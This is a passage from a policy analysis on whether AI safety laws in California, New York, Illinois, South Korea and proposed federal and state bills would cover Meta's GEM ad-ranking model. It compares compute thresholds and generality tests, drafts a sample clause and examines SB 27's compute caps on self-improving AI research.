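Whistleblower protection also depends on the company's status, but it doesn't cover every employee. In Illinois, a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which involve frontier models. An engineer who works only on ad ranking usually wouldn't qualify, but one who evaluates the language model would.

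One product can also use both kinds of model. Meta already feeds descriptions from its Llama language models into ad rankers. If it used a frontier language model for this, the language model would remain covered and California's rules on internal use would apply to it, but GEM would not become a frontier model by taking the descriptions as input. Meta would have to consider whether using the language model this way could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

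A company that trained only an ad ranker, even with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would not be a frontier developer in any of the three states and would owe none of these duties. New York's original act, however, would have covered the company and required a safety protocol for its ad ranker.

### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* divides the law into three tracks: transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. Only the safety track depends on compute. It applies to "high-performance AI", and Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute. Operators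 of such systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the government on these measures.

At 10^25 FLOP, GEM would have a tenth of the compute in Korea's 10^26 FLOP threshold. At 2 × 10^26, it would have twice the required amount, but lawyers' summaries disagree about whether that is enough. Cooley describes compute as the only test. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a draft that required both 10^26 FLOP and a further condition. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* says a system qualifies either by passing 10^26 FLOP or by being designated as high-risk in some other way, but the firm also describes a compute threshold combined with "additional risk-based" criteria.

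On Cooley's reading, the larger GEM is high-performance AI and Meta has safety duties for it. Under the Chambers version, which follows the draft's wording most closely, Meta could argue that GEM doesn't meet the further condition. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the technical thresholds should cover only a very limited set of advanced models, which fits the narrower reading. None of these accounts mentions a test of whether a model can do many different tasks. If an ad ranker can avoid these duties, it's probably because its risk is low.

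The Korean threshold applies to the compute of an AI system, and an ad system contains hundreds of models besides GEM. Including them should make little difference, since five hundred smaller models at 10^21 FLOP each would add 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or half a percent of the threshold.

Confusing total compute with speed makes a much bigger difference. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*. Reaching that speed would take about 44 billion of the chips in the main estimate, so the rule would cover nobody. A company that relied on this summary would wrongly conclude that it could ignore the safety track.

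The high-impact track covers AI in fields such as energy, transport and finance, where automated decisions can seriously affect people. It is separate from the compute-based track, though Stimson notes that a system can fall under both. Ordinary product advertising is unlikely to qualify as high-impact, and raising GEM's compute from 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP would not change that.

### Federal arrangements in 2026

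The two main federal arrangements of 2026 are harder to classify. The June executive order concerns government access to AI models before release, and the September White House accord is an agreement with AI companies. In late August, the Center for Data Innovation described a bipartisan House draft that "would add a federal definition" of frontier models. It also urged Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities. Both points suggest that the June order had not settled which models count as frontier models for federal purposes.

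Meta therefore shouldn't assume that GEM's exclusion under state law would carry over to a federal commitment. Such a commitment could include the larger GEM if it applied to all models above a compute threshold instead of using the states' definition. Even then, a duty that begins when a model is released might not apply, because Meta uses GEM to run its own service and doesn't release it.

The House draft, the Great American AI Act, matches California's definition, so it would not cover GEM at either size. A different federal definition could also lead to a change in California's. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates, it must align them with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. A federal rule based on compute alone might therefore lead the department to recommend weakening the test that now excludes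 GEM, although the legislature would have to approve the change.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Compute figure | Generality test | GEM at 10^25 | GEM at 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Over 10^26 | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed (replaced) | Over 10^26 and over $100 million | No | Not covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Over 10^26 | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
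| Illinois act (from January 2027) | Over 10^26 | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2023 executive order, interim criterion (revoked) | Over 10^26 | No, on its plain wording | Not covered | Probably covered |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Over 10^26 and over $100 million | No | Not covered | Covered |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea (in force) | At least 10^26 | Apparently none, but perhaps a risk test | Not covered | Unclear |
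| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Over 10^26 | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |

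## Choosing a threshold and defining generality

GEM falls outside the American state laws for two separate reasons. Its training has probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, and it isn't a foundation model. Anyone drafting a new rule has to choose both a compute threshold and the wording of the generality test, and each choice affects the other. Proposals from late 2026 would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. GEM reaches that after about two months of training, so only the generality test would exempt it under those proposals.

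### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

Part of the case for a lower threshold is that a law that starts at 10^26 FLOP misses most of the recent models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in late 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Center for Data Innovation attributes such gaps to better training methods and to small models derived from large ones.

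Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would use a compute threshold of 10^25 and apply to large developers. Politico obtained a confidential draft in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

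California's AB 1, a December 2026 bill, would lower SB 53's threshold to the same number. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, calls it a tougher SB 53 with actual enforcement and says it carries out recommendations from a report by Governor Newsom's administration. The state had announced its plans for mandatory safety standards in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

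Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) is the official summary of AB 1, which would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before releasing them or using them internally. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The strongest requirements, such as accepting state-assigned evaluators who work inside the company, would apply only to "large frontier developers", which the bill defines as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

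David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks 10^25 FLOP is too low because the leading models take about 10^27, or 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks argues that the rule would help the companies already ahead, since smaller firms and independent developers would find compliance costs harder to absorb than the big laboratories would. In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that Anthropic's draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

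Sacks and McCandlish could both be right about the numbers, since the largest training runs may be near 10^27 FLOP while many very capable models take less than a tenth of that. They disagree about whether the law should target the largest runs or the most capable models. If the aim is to find models with dangerous abilities, McCandlish's point is more relevant, because training an equally capable model with less compute doesn't make it safer.

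Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If the price of computation keeps halving every two years, the same run will cost less than $1 million by 2030, so "eventually" is fair if the rule uses a fixed threshold with no other limit. But under AB 1, a start-up that spent $7 million on its one large model would be far below the $100 million line and would not have to accept evaluators. It might still have to assess the model and report incidents, since the official summary doesn't limit those duties to large developers.

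AB 1's more important change for start-ups may be how it measures size. SB 53 uses a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, then chaired by Bauer-Kahan, proposed a revenue threshold to spare smaller start-ups. A laboratory that has no sales but spends $150 million a year of its investors' money on frontier research would be a large developer under AB 1 but not under SB 53.

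### How many models each number would cover

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and two had taken more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these counts will grow by the end of 2028.

They started with the total compute available for AI and assumed it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They then assumed 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90 percent of all training compute.

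The table gives their median forecasts with 90 percent ranges, next to the time GEM would need to pass each number under the main assumptions above.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | GEM passes it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 (103–306) | 58 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 (45–148) | 19 months |

The Center for Data Innovation cites broadly similar projections from Epoch AI, with roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

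In April 2025, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered about 15 times as many models as a threshold of 10^26. By the end of 2028, on the median forecasts, it would cover only twice as many. The absolute difference still grows, from 28 models to 84, so an agency would need more staff for the lower threshold. It would need many more staff for either threshold than it did in 2025.

These forecasts are a poor guide to how many recommenders will cross the thresholds. Kumar and Manning fitted their model to 296 entries from a database of notable AI models, all from 2017 to 2023, before GEM existed. A model qualifies for the database if, for example, it has more than 1,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train, or has over a million monthly users. GEM would qualify on cost, but most recommenders' compute is unpublished. Kumar and Manning treat their medians as closer to lower bounds because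 the database omits some models.

They also considered a threshold that moves with the technology. If a rule covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35, which a regulator could plan for. But the threshold would depend on whichever developer spent the most on training. With the largest runs at 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and the rule would miss the Claude models that McCandlish described. A developer's duties could also change because of a rival's training run that the developer knew nothing about.

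### Why a lower number puts more weight on the generality test

At 10^26, the number alone excludes nearly every recommender whose compute outsiders can estimate, so a badly worded definition does little damage.

A rule worded like the 2023 executive order's interim criterion, but with a threshold of 10^25, would probably cover GEM after a training run of ordinary length. Meta would then have to file reports on a model that can't answer questions, and the regulator would have to review them.

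AB 1 seems to avoid this problem. The published summaries mention no change to SB 53's foundation-model test, and if the bill keeps that test, GEM would stay outside the law at 10^25, as it does at 10^26. But the lower threshold would leave more cases to be decided by the test, and its phrases about design and breadth of data were already the hardest parts of SB 53 to apply to GEM.

### Five forms of the test

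Lawmakers have used or could use at least five kinds of test to separate general-purpose models from narrow ones. Each gets some models wrong.

| What the test looks at | Example | Can a developer apply it before training? | A model it would misclassify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of training data and design intent | SB 53 | Yes | A recommender built from a language model that can still write |
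| Type of output | The European Commission's criterion | Yes | A robot controller that can do many kinds of work |
| Measured performance across tasks | A minimum score on a set of benchmarks | No | A language model whose lost skills are easy to restore |
| A list of exempt uses | An exemption for "recommender systems" | Yes | A chatbot's model that ranks a feed |
| Company size or spending | SB 27's $1 billion test | Mostly | GEM |

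A test of generality based on a model's training data and intended purpose gives developers early certainty, because they know both before training. But neither determines what the model can do afterwards. Google made its YouTube recommender, *PLUM*, by further training Gemini models on a mixture of half watch histories and half information about videos. Under SB 53's "designed for" wording, a company that did this could call its model narrow even if the model could still write programs.

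A regulator can quickly check what kind of output a model produces, and this test correctly separates GEM from a chatbot. But a test limited to text, images and video would miss a model that is general in another medium, such as one that outputs only motor commands but enables robots to cook, repair cars and handle laboratory samples. The test also wrongly includes speech transcription software, which is why the European Commission needed an exception.

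A drafter also has to specify whether generality depends on the model's output or the product's. PLUM's users see only videos, because software translates the codes the model generates into items from YouTube's catalogue. But Google added those codes to Gemini's vocabulary, which still contains ordinary words. A test based on what the product displays would therefore treat PLUM as narrow, while a test based on what the model can generate might not.

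Testing a model's performance on many tasks comes closest to measuring what lawmakers worry about. But testing comes too late for duties that should begin before training, and someone has to choose the tasks and the pass mark.

The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* shows how much depends on that choice. Kuaishou, the Chinese video company, adapted Alibaba's open language model Qwen3 to recommend videos, ads and products. It then gave the original and the adapted models the same general tests. These are the results for the versions with 8 billion parameters, when allowed to reason before answering:

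| Test | Original Qwen3 | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 54.8% | 49.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| Questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 72.4% | 53.4% |

A 60 percent pass mark on the last test would classify the original as general-purpose and the recommender as narrow, while a rule based on the mathematics test would classify both as general-purpose. By any ordinary standard, a model that solves 95 percent of those mathematics problems and also picks ads has more than one skill.

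The same report shows that a low score may not last. After the main stage of adaptation, the model was worse at reasoning and following instructions. Kuaishou restored much of the loss with further training. In part of that training, the recommender answered 200,000 general questions and the original Qwen3 graded its output word by word. Even at 20,000 tokens per answer, this part would take 4 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP of training by the 6PD formula. A company could therefore submit a model for testing while its general skills were low and restore them afterwards for very little money.

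A law could also count tasks too finely. Kuaishou's benchmark has eight tasks, and five of them consist of choosing items to recommend under slightly different conditions. If the law counted those five separately, a pure recommender would appear to have a wide range of abilities.

A list of exempt uses is the simplest way to exclude Meta's GEM, which would be exempt if the list included "ranking advertisements". But an exemption for ranking posts, read literally, could also exempt a chatbot's model if a platform used it for that purpose. Lists also go out of date. A very large model trained to predict traffic or crop yields would be subject to the rules until a legislature added that use to the list.

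A test based on a company's size and spending helps determine how much the company can afford to do, but not what kind of model it has. Meta would meet any size test, so a rule with only a compute threshold and a size test would cover its recommender model GEM but exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous general-purpose model.

Spending on frontier AI seems a better measure than revenue, but that depends on what counts as frontier AI. Lifland and colleagues explain that SB 27 counts both compute and staff pay toward its $1 billion threshold. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, running GEM's 4,000 chips for a year costs about $105 million, excluding staff pay. If the law treated GEM as frontier AI, a company that trained nothing else could exceed AB 1's $100 million threshold on chip costs alone. A sound generality test would exclude all of that spending.

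Of the five, performance is the best basis for the definition, and output is the best basis for deciding who has to prove what. A company whose model can't produce language or operate machines shouldn't have to run benchmarks to show that the model is narrow, while a company whose model can do these things is in a good position to test it. Regulators can then use spending to decide how heavy the duties are.

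### Recommenders that can still write

Recommenders made from language models are the hardest to classify under any of these tests. For each one, a drafter needs to know what it outputs, which of the language model's abilities it kept, and whose training compute counts toward the total.

#### PLUM

*PLUM* starts by giving every YouTube video a short code, which software derives from the video's content. The parts of the code go from coarse to fine, so similar videos tend to have codes that begin the same way. Google adds these codes to the vocabulary of a Gemini model and trains the model on about 260 billion tokens of watch histories and video information. The model learns, for instance, which titles and topics go with which codes. Finally, Google trains it to generate the code of the next video a person will click on.

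The finished model outputs codes, and more than 95 percent of them match a real video. The model works well enough that Google uses it on YouTube. When engineers added its suggestions to the existing system, the click rate on panels of short videos rose by about 5 percent.

Its remaining abilities are less clear. After the middle stage, the model could still write freely and learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In one demonstration, it sensibly completed a sentence about a video after seeing only the video's code. But that was before the final stage of training, which rewards only video codes. That stage may have destroyed the model's ability to write or only hidden it, and the published examples don't show which. A rule should therefore require a test of the finished model.

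PLUM's compute is easier to estimate. The main version has about 4.2 billion parameters but uses only 900 million of them for any one token. It trains on roughly 250 million examples a day. If each is 1,536 tokens long, as in Google's scaling experiments, the daily total is:

6 × (9 × 10^8) × (2.5 × 10^8) × 1,536 ≈ 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A year of this comes to about 7.6 × 10^23, or less than a tenth of 10^25. The underlying language model is small, so even if Google trained it on 10 trillion tokens, that would add only about 5 × 10^22. PLUM is therefore well below every American threshold, whichever stages a regulator counts.

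That would change if a company adapted one of its largest language models in the same way. The original training might take 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the adaptation less than 10^24, so almost all of the total would come from the original training. A rule that counted only the adaptation would let the company turn a frontier model into an unregulated one with a few months of extra training.

A company might also avoid the question by not starting from a language model. Google compared a recommender that began as Gemini with an otherwise identical one that began with random parameters. When both went through the middle and final stages, the Gemini version's top ten suggestions included the video a person actually chose 28 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the other. Without the middle stage, the gap was larger, at 23 against 19 percent. This was one experiment with one size of model,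 but if the result holds more widely, companies facing a generality test that is stricter on recommenders made from language models could get nearly the same recommendations from a model that was never trained to write.

#### OpenOneRec

Kuaishou tried to preserve its model's general skills to the end of training, while PLUM's developers kept them only partway through. According to the *OpenOneRec Technical Report*, the company mixed general text, much of it about mathematics, science and programming, into the recommendation data. Judging by its scores, the finished model is a language model that also makes recommendations. It can suggest an ad by generating the ad's code, and it can explain in words why a person might like a video.

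The rule needs an output test based on what the model's parameters can generate, since a platform could easily display the suggestions and hide the text. A list exempting recommenders would also fail here because it would exempt this model, which is a recommender and has predicting the next ad a person will click as one of its eight benchmark tasks.

Alibaba trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Kuaishou then adapted the model, using up to 130 billion tokens for the main part of that work, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than half a percent of Alibaba's compute, far below the one-third threshold at which the European Commission would treat Kuaishou as a provider in its own right.

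Even together, the two companies used only about a sixth of 10^25 FLOP, so OpenOneRec is too small for AB 1 or SB 53 to cover, even though it is general-purpose by ability. A generality test doesn't have to exclude every recommender, because the compute threshold still excludes the small ones.

#### A chatbot's model that ranks a feed

Some feeds now use a general chatbot model directly. The model rates each post on how well it suits the user, or how hostile or informative it is, and other software sorts the posts by these ratings. The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used in their experiment on X worked in much the same way.

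Nobody has adapted the model in this case, so it keeps all its abilities, even if the platform prompts it to output only a single number per post. All of the developer's training compute counts, and the platform adds none because running a model isn't training. The model should therefore be classified as it would be in a chatbot, and sending it posts to rank shouldn't make the platform its developer.

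If the platform collected millions of these judgments and trained a small model to imitate them, the small model should count as narrow, even though its training data came from a general-purpose model. It would output only scores and would never have been able to write.

### A sample clause

The following wording combines a performance test with a presumption based on output. It uses 10^25 because efficient language models would otherwise escape.

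1. A "covered model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train.
2. A model is "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever its developer designed it to do or uses it for. Predicting how people will respond to ads, videos, products or other items is a single task.
3. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its parameters can generate text, computer code, or commands for operating computers or machines, or if it reuses parameters from a model that could.
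4. The developer may rebut this presumption with test results. They must show that the model is competent only at a narrow set of tasks, and that this would remain true after further training with 10^22 operations.
5. The number of operations includes all training of the model, before and after release, and all training of any earlier model whose parameters it reuses.
6. A company that modifies another company's model becomes its developer only if the modification takes more than one-third of the operations used to train the original.
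7. The strictest duties apply only to developers that spent more than $100 million in the previous year on developing general-purpose models.

The allowance of 10^22 operations in paragraph 4 is meant to expose skills that adaptation has suppressed. It is about 50 times the estimate above for Kuaishou's session of 200,000 questions, and would cost about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. It can't be much higher, because a large enough allowance would let a regulator train a new language model inside any narrow one and then call the result general-purpose. Training GPT-3 took about 30 times as many operations. Training methods have improved since then, so the legislature would need to review the figure regularly.

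"Competently" and "distinct" are still open to argument, as they are in the EU definition. Paragraph 2 removes the dispute most likely to affect ad rankers, but a regulator would still have to publish a list of tests and pass marks. The clause also leaves out narrow biological models such as Evo 2, which need a separate rule.

#### GEM

GEM passes 10^25 operations after about 58 days, so its classification depends on the generality test. It generates probabilities, and nothing Meta has published suggests that it reuses parameters from a language model, so it isn't presumed to be general. Everything it is known to do counts as one task under paragraph 2. GEM therefore isn't a covered model, and it wouldn't become one at 2 × 10^26 operations.

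Using descriptions from Meta's Llama language models as input wouldn't trigger paragraph 3. If Meta built part of a Llama model into GEM, the presumption would apply and Meta would have to run the tests. GEM would probably pass them if that part could only summarize text as a list of numbers.

#### A PLUM-type model

Suppose a company trains a language model with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^23 to turn it into a video recommender. The total is just over 5 × 10^25, and the presumption applies because the recommender reuses the language model's parameters. The company has to test the recommender with ordinary written questions, train it a little further and test it again. If the recommender can still program or answer science questions in either test, it is a covered model, even if the public sees only videos. It is exempt if it has lost those abilities and the extra training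 doesn't restore them.

If a second company had adapted the first company's model in the same way, it would have used less than half a percent of the original compute. Under paragraph 6, the second company wouldn't be the developer, and the first company would still have its duties for the original model. These questions don't arise for Google's published version of PLUM because its total compute is far below 10^25.

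#### A language model

The clause covers a chatbot's model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, because the model generates text and its developer could not show that it performs only a narrow set of tasks. The model remains covered even if a platform uses it only to rank a feed. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude it, as SB 53 does now.

Suppose a start-up trains a language model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations and spends $20 million that year on all its AI development. The law covers the model, so the start-up must meet the basic duties, but paragraph 7 exempts it from the strictest ones. Sacks would still object to the basic duties, and whether they are too heavy depends on what the rest of the law requires. A small firm can file a simple incident report with little effort, but a full assessment of catastrophic risk might take several of its engineers away from other work.

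## Limiting frontier development without limiting other machine learning

A legislature could use a definition like the one in the sample clause to determine who has to assess a model and report on it. It could also use the definition to determine who may train a model at all, but mistakes would then be much more serious.

If a regulator wrongly treats GEM as a frontier model, a reporting law would take up some of Meta's staff time, while a ban would force Meta to stop training GEM. The model's predictions would then get worse as new ads and products appeared, and no later ruling could restore the sales advertisers lost in the meantime. Xiong and colleagues valued one upgrade to Meta's ad ranking at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so delaying an upgrade of that size by three months would cost at least $50 million.

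Mistaking a dangerous general-purpose model for a narrow one is also more serious under a ban than under a reporting law. Regulators would miss one report under the reporting law, but the ban would fail at its only purpose. A drafter therefore can't make a ban safe just by defining the covered models more narrowly.

Legislators have found it hard to pass even light requirements without narrowing them. California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, but according to a California Assembly analysis, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The scope of a law that limits development will matter more than the scope of a disclosure law to everyone it might cover.

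### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which in turn do the same. Becker fears that this process could outrun human control. He argued in The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) that "we have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back".

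The bill would slow the largest developers in two ways, both starting on 1 April 2027. The first is the R&D compute cap, which limits the percentage of computing power a developer may use for frontier AI research and development. Lifland and colleagues describe this work as including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a waiting period that starts from the last change to a frontier model's parameters. During this period, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use its outputs to materially improve the design or training of frontier models.

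The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. Both limits apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months. By the earlier estimate, GEM's chips cost about $105 million a year, so a company that trained only one such ad model would be far below the $1 billion threshold even if the state wrongly counted that cost as frontier research. Meta also trains language models, which could put it over the threshold.

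The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Meta's GEM passes that figure in about two months, but it isn't a foundation model under the test in SB 53. If the bill covered GEM, the waiting period would never end, because Meta keeps retraining the model and each update would restart the wait. Meta could probably go on using GEM to rank ads, since that serves customers. But Meta also trains hundreds of smaller models on what GEM has learned, and a regulator who classified them all as frontier models could permanently forbid that training.

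The waiting period could affect ad ranking even if GEM is exempt. Suppose Meta trains a new language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants it to describe ads for the rankers, as its Llama models already do. If the four permitted uses are a complete list, Meta may have to wait unless describing ads counts as serving customers. If the bill forbids only frontier research, Meta can start immediately. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that the wait applies only to frontier AI research would remove the ambiguity.

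From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could add to the cap and the waiting period by restricting progress in other ways or requiring a minimum share of compute for safety. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Large training runs often take two to four months, so a developer could start one under one cap and finish it under another.

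The office would have to make certain findings before intervening and review less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The office could catch a mistake about a commercial model through such a review, but only if it considers individual companies as well as the industry as a whole.

The penalties also make the definitions important. For each violation, the Attorney General could seek daily fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. At 0.1 percent, a company with $100 billion in revenue could owe $100 million a day, even if nearly all of that revenue came from ads unrelated to the violation.

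### Which compute counts in the total

A cap on the share of compute that goes to frontier research depends on the total as well as on the research. In symbols:

F ≤ c × T

F is the compute used for frontier research, c is the cap, and T is the company's total compute. A company that trains language models and also ranks ads could have a much larger T than one that only does AI research.

Suppose a rule caps frontier research at 20 percent of a company's compute. A lab with 100 units may use 20 for frontier research. Another firm has 300 units, with 100 used by its AI lab and 200 by its ad business. If the cap is based on all 300 units, the firm may use 60 for frontier research. If it is based only on the AI lab's compute, the firm may use 20, the same as the first lab.

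How much compute each company has to give up depends on how much it was using before to make its AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an illustrative company that devotes 66 percent of its compute to that. In the table, both AI labs are assumed to start at 66 percent.

| Company and rule | Compute counted | Frontier research allowed | Cut from 66 units |
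|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab with no other business | 100 | 20 | 46 |
| Firm with an ad business, all compute counted | 300 | 60 | 6 |
| Firm with an ad business, only AI-lab compute counted | 100 | 20 | 46 |

Counting all compute would require the firm with the ad business to cut its frontier research by 9 percent and its rival to cut by 70 percent. The gap would widen as the ad business grew, because every 10 units added for ads would allow 2 more units of frontier research, even though ranking ads does not make that research safer.

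The opposite error is to count ad training as frontier research. Suppose the firm uses 50 of its 200 ad units to train rankers and the rest to run them. If all 300 units count toward the total, ad training takes up 50 of the 60 units allowed, leaving 10 for language models. If the state counts only the lab and the ad training, the total is 150 and the allowance is 30. The firm would then have to cut its ad training by 20 units even if it stopped all work on language models.

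Published accounts of SB 27 don't make clear whether ad-ranking compute counts in the total. Lifland and colleagues describe the cap as a given percentage of a developer's compute, without limiting that compute to general-purpose AI, which favors counting everything. The monthly reports also favor counting everything if they have to cover the whole company. Data Governance Signal lists three categories for these reports: reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Ad ranking could well count as serving customers. But the bill is meant to slow frontier research, and a total that includes ads would let Meta continue that research almost as before. Becker could remove the doubt by defining the total as compute used to develop, run or protect general-purpose models.

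That definition would still leave some cases unclear, such as a language model that writes descriptions for an ad ranker. Running the language model should probably count toward the total, because it is general-purpose whatever Meta uses it for, but training the ranker on those descriptions should not.

The unit of measurement makes a difference too. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them, which Lifland and colleagues consider unfair and open to manipulation. Ad rankers tend to use their chips less fully than language models do, so they look smaller in operations than in chip-hours. Suppose the firm runs 100 chips on language models at 40 percent utilization and 200 chips on ads at 22 percent:

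- In chip-hours, a 20 percent cap allows frontier research on 0.2 × 300 = 60 chips.
- In operations, the total is 100 × 0.40 + 200 × 0.22 = 84 units. The cap allows 16.8 of them, which is 42 chips at 40 percent utilization.

If the ad chips don't count, both methods allow 20 chips. Leaving ads out therefore makes the cap fairer and less sensitive to how a company measures.

Some people who like the bill still have doubts about its fractional caps. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, an OpenAI employee, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of them. A cap set as a fixed number of operations would not depend on the rest of a company's business. It would be harder on the largest labs, though, and the state would have to revise it as developers found ways to get more from the same compute.

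### What the bill's supporters would change

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, think the cap and the waiting period complement each other. The cap would slow research as soon as it took effect. The waiting period would matter more once AI could do most of the research itself, because the newest model couldn't immediately start work on its successor. They estimate that the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so, which they would want to use for safety research and for reaching federal and international agreements.

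Their main objection is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below this threshold may be better at AI research than the older, larger models that the limits would allow after a wait of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

Dropping the exemption for small models would make the limits more effective, but it would also remove the size threshold that keeps most ordinary machine learning out of them. A law that capped "AI research and development" by large developers at any model size could cover a spam filter, a speech recognizer and each of the hundreds of small models that learn from GEM. A company could spend more on classifying its projects than some of them cost to train. If legislators drop the exemption, they need a generality test that works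 for small models, or a definition of frontier research based on the work's purpose.

A spending test raises the same problem. It counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP, so Lifland and colleagues worry that some developers will stay outside the law by working on smaller ones. Counting all AI spending would cover those developers, but it would also cover retailers and banks that spend $1 billion a year on forecasting, fraud detection and recommendations. Counting only spending on general-purpose models, whatever their size, would cover the developers without covering these retailers and banks.

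Limits that start in April could also come too late. One member of the group gives May 2027 as the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, and the other members' medians fall later that year. Nobody yet knows how strict the limits will be, and the group thinks the definition of the waiting period may be too vague to enforce.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested some alternatives. The government could measure the capabilities of frontier models, for instance with a single index built from many benchmarks, and adjust the required shares of compute as capabilities rose. It could also limit the capabilities of the models that companies may use to automate AI research, and perhaps raise that limit over time.

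A cap on capability separates GEM from a language model better than any compute threshold. GEM can't write code or plan an experiment, so it would never come near such a cap, and neither would most narrow models. To enforce the cap, the government would need good tests and access to models inside the companies. Benchmarks also measure some skills better than others, so a model with a modest overall score could still be very useful to AI researchers.

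Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Much of the disagreement over the bill depends on this judgment. Delaying some commercial models by mistake is a small harm by comparison if self-improving AI is that close and that dangerous, but if it is ten years away, the bill would cause the same mistakes for a decade with little benefit.

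### Bans on development

A cap lets a company decide which research to give up. A ban doesn't, so its definition has to be right the first time.

#### SB 11

California's SB 11 is a moratorium. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes what is very probably the same bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's proposal to temporarily pause development of technology for recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also reports a temporary moratorium on "self-improving artificial intelligence". Neither article mentions a compute threshold or an exemption for narrow models.

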